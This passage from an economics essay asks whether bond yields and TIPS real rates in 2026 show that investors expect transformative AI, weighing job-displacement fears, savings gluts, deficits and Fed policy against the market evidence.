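Treasury yields could also fall because investors expect *more* growth. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, start from the fact that the government must ultimately repay its debt out of budget surpluses. Faster growth raises tax revenue a lot and spending only a little. Health spending on the elderly, for example, depends mostly on how many people turn 65, and pensioners' benefits rise with prices, not wages, once they start claiming. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion.

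Kung and colleagues found that the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 9 basis points over the fifteen days around each of 17 AI releases. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would add $1.3 trillion, or about 4 percent, to the value of US debt and lower Treasury yields by about 70 basis points. By that estimate, each release would have to raise expected growth by only about 0.01 percentage points to explain the fall in yields, which is much easier to believe than a large fall in growth.

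Their estimate is very sensitive to growth, though, because they assume that the government runs deficits for 30 years, so the whole value of its debt depends on surpluses after 2055. Wachter and Wachter's estimate was far smaller, at 20 to 40 basis points for 2 percentage points of extra growth. If that is right, each release would have to add between 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points to expected growth to cause a 9-basis-point fall, which is implausible.

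Lawmakers may also spend the extra money. Kung and colleagues acknowledge that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. The Brookings working paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* adds that AI could raise the government's interest costs and perhaps defence spending. If AI displaces many workers, the government would also collect less tax on wages and probably pay more in benefits. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) includes displacement and a larger capital share of income in its scenarios for federal debt.

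Kung and colleagues assume that expectations of faster growth still push up the real interest rate, which rises roughly one for one with growth in the long run. In their account, Treasury yields fall because investors want less compensation for the risk of holding government debt. The safe rate could therefore be rising even as Treasury yields fall.

### Which explanations fit the evidence

PIMCO's main explanation is fear of job displacement, which could temporarily lower the neutral rate even if AI later raises growth. The table compares this explanation with others, including a savings glut in which richer owners save more.

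| What happened | Lower expected growth | Fear of displacement | Savings glut | Safer US debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real yields fell when AI forecasts moved closer | Only if faster AI slows growth | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Short-term real yields fell too | Could fit | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| Corporate bond yields fell too | Fits | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| About half of the fall was term premium | Doesn't fit | Could fit | Could fit | Fits |
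| Yields rose around open releases | Unclear | Doesn't fit | Could fit | Doesn't fit |
| Share prices as a whole hardly moved | Fits | Could fit | Doesn't fit | Could fit |

Short-term yields are the best evidence for fear of displacement. Around the 17 faster releases, TIPS yields fell at every maturity, and most at short ones. A construction boom should keep short-term real yields high, and extra tax revenue decades from now has little effect on two-year yields. Short-term inflation expectations rose slightly around those releases, though not significantly, which is some evidence against another explanation: that investors expected the Federal Reserve to cut rates because AI lowers inflation, as its current chair, Kevin Warsh, argues. The evidence from short-term yields is not strong, however, because Björkegren also found that one-year yields hardly moved around either kind of release.

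Corporate bonds count against the idea that yields fell because US debt became safer. If yields had fallen only because the government's finances improved, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened, and around the faster releases it didn't. The price of five-year insurance against a US government default hardly moved either. This is not decisive, because a government can also avoid repaying in full by letting inflation rise, which default insurance doesn't cover. If investors became less worried about inflation, they would accept a smaller term premium on ordinary Treasuries, but that would not explain why TIPS yields fell too.

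The risk of displacement could also lower the term premium, the extra yield investors require for holding long-term bonds. If frightening AI news lowers interest rates, these bonds gain value just when workers' prospects get worse. Worried investors may then accept a smaller premium because the bonds act as insurance.

Björkegren's result is harder to explain by fear of displacement. If that fear lowered yields, they should fall around both open and closed releases, because workers have at least as much to fear from open models, which cost companies 70 to 90 percent less than closed ones of similar ability. The savings glut fits better, because a closed model sends profits to a few companies and open competitors take some of those profits away, leaving rich owners with less to save. Shares in large American technology companies seem to have done worse around open releases in 2023 and 2024,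 but the estimates are imprecise.

The savings glut explanation works only if owners get richer, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the S&P 500 or in shares of the chipmaker Nvidia around AI releases. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that companies more exposed to AI beat less exposed ones around 29 major releases, but if the whole market stays flat, such gains mostly move wealth from some shareholders to others. A flat market fits fear of displacement better, because in Maresca's model with workers who can buy only bonds, the safe rate falls while the return that investors require on shares rises.

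Fear of displacement would also have to explain why forward rates fell for years 11 to 20. A wave of job losses that ended within a decade would lower rates only until then, so investors would have to expect the risk to last, or have no idea when it will come. At the levels of worry in current surveys, the extra saving would lower the real rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, about as much as two releases did on average. Christensen and Rudebusch add that there is no sign in saving rates of the extra caution this explanation requires. Fear of displacement could explain most of the fall only if bond investors were pricing in far more fear than workers now report.

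## Can bond yields hide an approaching AI transformation?

Bond yields could stay low while investors expect transformative AI, if fear of displacement roughly cancels the effect of expected growth. The more likely one thinks this is, the weaker low yields are as evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI. American real yields rose by about a percentage point during 2026, but several of the likely causes have nothing to do with AI.

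### What low yields reveal

In an example with invented numbers, investors expect transformative AI soon in 500 of 1,000 economies. Yields are low in 90 percent of the economies where investors don't expect it, or 450 economies. Where they do expect it and only the growth-expectations effect operates, yields are low in 5 percent, or 25 economies. Investors therefore expect transformative AI in only 25 of the 475 economies with low yields. An observer who sees low yields should lower her probability that investors expect it from 50 percent to about 5 percent.

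This is roughly how Chow and colleagues reasoned from the low rates of 2022. Now suppose that in 200 of the 500 economies where investors expect transformative AI, displacement risk offsets growth and yields have an 80 percent chance of being low. Then 160 of those 200 economies have low yields, as do 15 of the other 300, for a total of 175. Yields are also low in the same 450 economies where investors don't expect transformative AI. An observer who sees low yields now puts the chance that investors expect it at 175 out of 625, or 28 percent.

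| Weight on the model in which displacement offsets growth | Belief after seeing low yields |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 40% | 28% |
| 100% | 47% |

The first few percentage points of weight on the displacement model matter most. Someone who gives the model only a one-in-ten chance of being right should already think an AI transformation is more than twice as likely as she would if she gave the model no weight. Low yields can therefore be much weaker evidence against an approaching transformation even if the model is probably wrong.

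The conclusion also depends on the starting belief. An observer who was initially 80 percent sure that investors expected transformative AI would end up 18 percent sure if she considered only the growth effect, and 61 percent sure if she gave the displacement model a 40 percent weight.

A weight of 40 percent looks too high for fear of displacement alone. In the break-even example, the risk had to be far greater than past layoffs suggest, and few workers report saving more because of AI. But in other models, yields also stay low while investors expect a great deal from AI. Saving by rich owners could lower yields for the later years of a thirty-year bond, and an uncertain boom moves the safe rate much less than a certain one. A combined weight of 40 percent for all these possibilities seems reasonable.

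Investors may be badly informed, in which case even a perfect reading of their expectations would reveal little about AI itself.

### Yields are no longer low

Yields on long-term TIPS averaged −0.31 percent in 2021 and 2.45 percent in 2025 (St. Louis Fed, *Treasury Long-Term Average (Over 10 Years), Inflation-Indexed*, 2026). The Treasury sold new ten-year TIPS in January at a real yield of 1.94 percent (Tipswatch, *In a volatile week, auction of new 10-year TIPS*, 2026). By 3 December the ten-year real yield was 2.95 percent (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026), and the ordinary ten-year Treasury yielded 5.08 percent.

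Consumer prices in October were 4.1 percent higher than a year earlier, but the gap between the ordinary and real ten-year yields is only about 2.1 percentage points, so investors evidently expect inflation to fall. Over the year to 2 December, the real yield rose by 1.06 percentage points and the ordinary yield by 0.96, according to EconoTimes. The rise in the ordinary yield therefore came entirely from the real yield, while compensation for inflation fell slightly.

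A ten-year real yield of 2.95 percent is high compared with the long-term average of 0.99 percent in YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026). But Klein's *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (2026) points out that real rates were higher at the start of the late-1990s productivity boom than in August 2026. The ten-year real yield has risen since then, from an average of 2.40 percent that month, so some of that gap has closed.

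The thirty-year real rate has risen from 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 to about 3.3 percent. If AI explained the entire 1.7-point rise, Chow and colleagues' model would imply that investors see about a 30 percent chance of transformative AI arriving within twenty years. But there are good reasons to think that most of the rise has other causes.

### Deficits, data centres, growth and the Fed

The economist Robin Brooks (2026) argues in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* that long-term yields contain a growing risk premium because American public debt is out of control. He doubts that AI companies' borrowing is responsible, since companies as a group are borrowing far less heavily than they did around the technology bubble of the early 2000s, while government borrowing is large by historical standards. The federal deficit is about 6 percent of GDP, which Wolfers (2026), in *Three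 Borrowers Walk Into The Bond Market*, calls the largest since the Second World War outside a war or a recession.

Large deficits don't easily explain why real yields rose by a full percentage point in a year, because the deficits are not new. By Rachel's estimate of how debt affects the real rate, investors would have had to add almost 90 percent of GDP to their forecasts of government debt within twelve months to cause that rise.

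Deficits probably explain part of the rise in yields, mainly at the longest maturities. Lenders' confidence may have changed more than the amount of debt, and Wolfers makes a similar point, that the visible lack of political will to reduce the deficit is new. But lenders who doubt a government that can print its own money should mainly fear inflation, and compensation for inflation did not rise. Lawler's comparison of models also mostly traced the 2026 rise to higher expected short rates, which leaves little room for a growing risk premium.

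Borrowing for AI is at least new. Wolfers cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $500 billion of AI debt in 2026, roughly a quarter of the federal deficit. But the estimated effect is too small to explain the whole rise. Rachel puts the effect of four years of the largest companies' AI investment at only about a tenth of a point, and the immediate effect would have to be about ten times that.

Stronger growth is the third possible explanation. Ed Yardeni, who runs a market research firm, attributes the surge in yields mostly to nominal GDP growing faster than investors had expected. Phillips (2026) writes in *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher* that the sell-off that took the thirty-year yield to its highest level since 2004 sped up after a very strong early report on the economy in September.

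The rise in real rates is about as large as expected productivity gains from AI would imply. An investor told Klein that the share prices of the main AI companies imply an extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year for the next five to ten years. With Chow and colleagues' average coefficient of 0.53, that would raise ten-year real rates by 0.8 points, and with γ at 1 by 1.5 points. The actual rise lies between the two. Real rates also rose during the last productivity boom, when output per hour grew by 3.6 percent a year for about eight years, compared with 1.7 percent before.

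So far, however, most of the growth is only expected. In the first part of the same essay, Klein calculates that output per hour in the second quarter of 2026 was about 2 percent higher than a year earlier, only slightly above its long-term trend. An extra 1.5 points a year would repeat the 1990s and fall far short of transformative AI. If this account is correct, bond investors believe AI is a useful technology, but yields are very weak evidence of whether they expect anything more.

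Finally, the Federal Reserve is fighting inflation, and raising rates to slow the economy pushes up short-term real rates whatever investors think about AI. On 1 December, money markets fully priced in a quarter-point rate increase for the following week, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). The two-year yield had risen by 1.34 percentage points over the year, more than the ten-year yield.

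### The October scare

In October, bad news about AI finance gave investors a reason to doubt the boom. The bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell below 80 cents on the dollar, and the debt of several large data-centre projects also lost value. The research firm Gartner estimated that data-centre operators would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn healthy returns, but projected only $3.6 trillion.

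Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, records that on 15 October the ten-year Treasury yield fell 9 basis points to 5.10 percent and the thirty-year yield fell 10 to 5.43 percent. Yields fell despite two higher-than-expected inflation reports, which would normally push them up. A week later, the ten-year yield went below 5 percent for the first time in a month.

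Yardeni thinks investors were lowering their growth forecasts, since AI construction has become a major source of American growth. International Business Times' *AI Debt Fears Leads Investors To Seek Safer Havens* (2026) attributes the same fall in Treasury yields to investors selling technology shares and buying government bonds for safety. A third possibility is that investors expected AI companies to borrow less. All three would lower yields, so the fall alone doesn't show which of them caused it.

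This counts against fear of displacement as the main influence on yields that month. Bad news for the companies building AI should have reassured workers, who would then have saved less, pushing yields up.

The October fall also makes the release-date studies harder to interpret. Yields fell around the release of better models, which is good news about what AI can do, and also fell on bad news about whether AI companies can pay their debts. Both kinds of news can lower yields, but if they do, a falling yield isn't a simple gauge of how much investors expect from AI.

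### The November sell-off

AI shares fell again in the first week of November, after the midterm elections, as investors worried about tighter rules and permitting for data centres. Brooks treats the sell-off as a natural experiment. If AI construction had pushed long-term yields up, yields should have fallen when its prospects got worse, but he finds that the sell-off had essentially no effect on them.

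Brooks cites two pieces of evidence. The forward rate on a ten-year loan starting in ten years did not fall that week. The two-year yield also rose by 5 basis points after the 6 November jobs report showed 165,000 new jobs, when forecasters had expected 70,000. If American growth depended on AI, Brooks would have expected a smaller response than usual to good jobs news. He concludes that deficits explain the high long-term yields.

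The forward rate is weaker evidence than it looks. AI companies need to borrow over the next few years, which should raise interest rates in those years but has little reason to affect loans made between 2036 and 2046. Brooks's own chart shows that the yields this borrowing should affect, the two-year and ten-year, fell that week. dpa-AFX's *Treasuries Give Back Ground Following Stronger-Than-Expected Jobs Data* (2026) reports that Treasury prices had been rising for several sessions before the jobs report.

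His result suggests that something other than data centres, plausibly deficits, is holding up very distant rates. It is much weaker evidence about the ten-year yield. It is also hard to isolate causes in a single week that contained an election, a war and a surprising jobs report.

The ten-year real yield was volatile over the following weeks. EconoTimes reported that it rose from 2.63 percent on 6 November to 2.92 percent on 16 November. It had fallen back to 2.77 percent by 22 November, when Lange (2026) published *10-Year TIPS Pay 2.77% Above Inflation. Here's How Dividend Stocks Compare*. In the week to 2 December it rose by 0.18 percentage points, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq gained 5 percent at about the same time.

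Ten-year yields and AI shares moved in the same direction in October, early November and early December. Changes in growth forecasts, borrowing plans or demand for safe assets would all have that effect. Fear of displacement would tend to move yields and AI shares in opposite directions, as news that a singularity is more likely does in Chen's model.

### Why high yields are not a clean signal

Different combinations of causes can produce the same real yield. Suppose expected growth from AI adds 1.5 percentage points, fear of displacement subtracts 1.5, and deficits and the Fed add 1. The yield rises by 1 point, as it would if investors ignored AI and only deficits and the Fed had changed.

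In the original example of the thousand economies, yields had only a 10 percent chance of being high unless investors expected transformative AI. Seeing high yields would therefore have raised the observer's belief from 50 to 87 percent, even with a 40 percent weight on the displacement model. She would learn little from yields in a year of war, 4 percent inflation and large deficits, when they could easily be high without AI. If the chance of that were 50 percent, high yields would raise her belief only to 57 percent, and low yields would lower it only to 41 percent.

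Deficits and central banks can explain a rise of one or two points in yields, but hardly a real yield of 10 percent in a country with stable institutions. A real yield that high would be strong evidence that investors expected enormous growth or, as in Maresca's race, a scramble for capital. Ordinary causes can easily explain the current level.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

Other prices and data could narrow down the causes. The shape of the real yield curve is the easiest to check because TIPS trade every day. The table gives the figures at the end of trading on 3 December, from *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026) by the Chinese business news service Yicai.

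| Maturity | Ordinary Treasury | TIPS (real yield) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.86% | 2.81% | 2.05 points |
| 10 years | 5.07% | 2.93% | 2.14 points |
| 30 years | 5.42% | 3.31% | 2.11 points |

These yields imply a real rate of about 3.0 percent for years 3 to 10 and about 3.5 percent for years 11 to 30. In the Pompeu Fabra model, where a building boom gives way to a glut of saving, the thirty-year yield would be 0.7 percentage points below the ten-year yield, but it is 0.4 points above. These yields are consistent with investors expecting a later glut only if investors demand a term premium more than a point larger on thirty-year bonds than on ten-year ones.

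An upward-sloping yield curve fits a chance of transformative AI that grows over time, as in Chow and colleagues' baseline, but it also fits a modest term premium and worries about deficits. The change over the year is more informative. The two-year ordinary yield rose 0.38 percentage points more than the ten-year yield, which flattened the curve. Growing alarm about government debt decades from now should have steepened it, whereas a Fed fighting inflation or a burst of borrowing for data centres would flatten it.

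The equity premium would help to test the displacement account, since it is very high in Maresca's economy with workers who hold only bonds and negative in Chen's. But observers can't infer the premium from share prices without knowing how fast investors expect dividends to grow, which is what they are trying to find out. In Wachter and Wachter's calculation, the same prices fit a premium of about 2 percentage points if investors expect dividends to grow by 4 percent a year and 5 points if they expect 7 percent. Surveys of the returns investors expect, or option prices, which reflect how much risk they see, would provide a separate measure.

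Returns on capital avoid that problem because they come from company profits. If workers who fear losing their jobs buy more bonds, the safe rate should fall while the return on machines and software stays high, so the gap between them should widen. A building boom would raise both returns. In Maresca's race for capital, the return on machines would fall below the bond rate. However, the gap was already widening before AI, so the test is whether it widens faster. Measured profits also depend on companies' estimates of how quickly AI chips become obsolete. If the chips last three years and companies assume six, the measured return is too high.

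The most direct test would use household saving records to compare workers in exposed occupations with others who earn the same, before and after a major AI release. Researchers could measure how much each group puts into deposits, bonds and shares. More money in deposits and bonds among exposed workers would support the displacement explanation. More saving among people who already own a lot of shares would point to the glut of saving by rich owners. The national saving rate can't distinguish the two explanations because it adds both groups together.

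Another comparison is between countries, since fear of AI should lower rates less where displaced workers receive generous benefits. In the break-even example, insurance that replaced half the loss undid most of the effect of displacement risk.

Comparing yields across countries would be a poor test of whether fear of AI lowers interest rates, because savers can lend abroad. If frightened Americans buy bonds, some of the money will end up in Germany or Britain and lower yields there too. *Weekend reading* (The Investor, 2026) shows that long-term British yields also rose in 2026, even though most of the companies building AI are American. The cause could be the inflation, war and deficits that the two countries share, or American borrowing that drew in British savings. A better test would compare how much exposed workers in each country increase their saving after the same AI news. Workers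 in Denmark and Texas read about the same model on the same day, but they would lose very different amounts if they lost their jobs to it.
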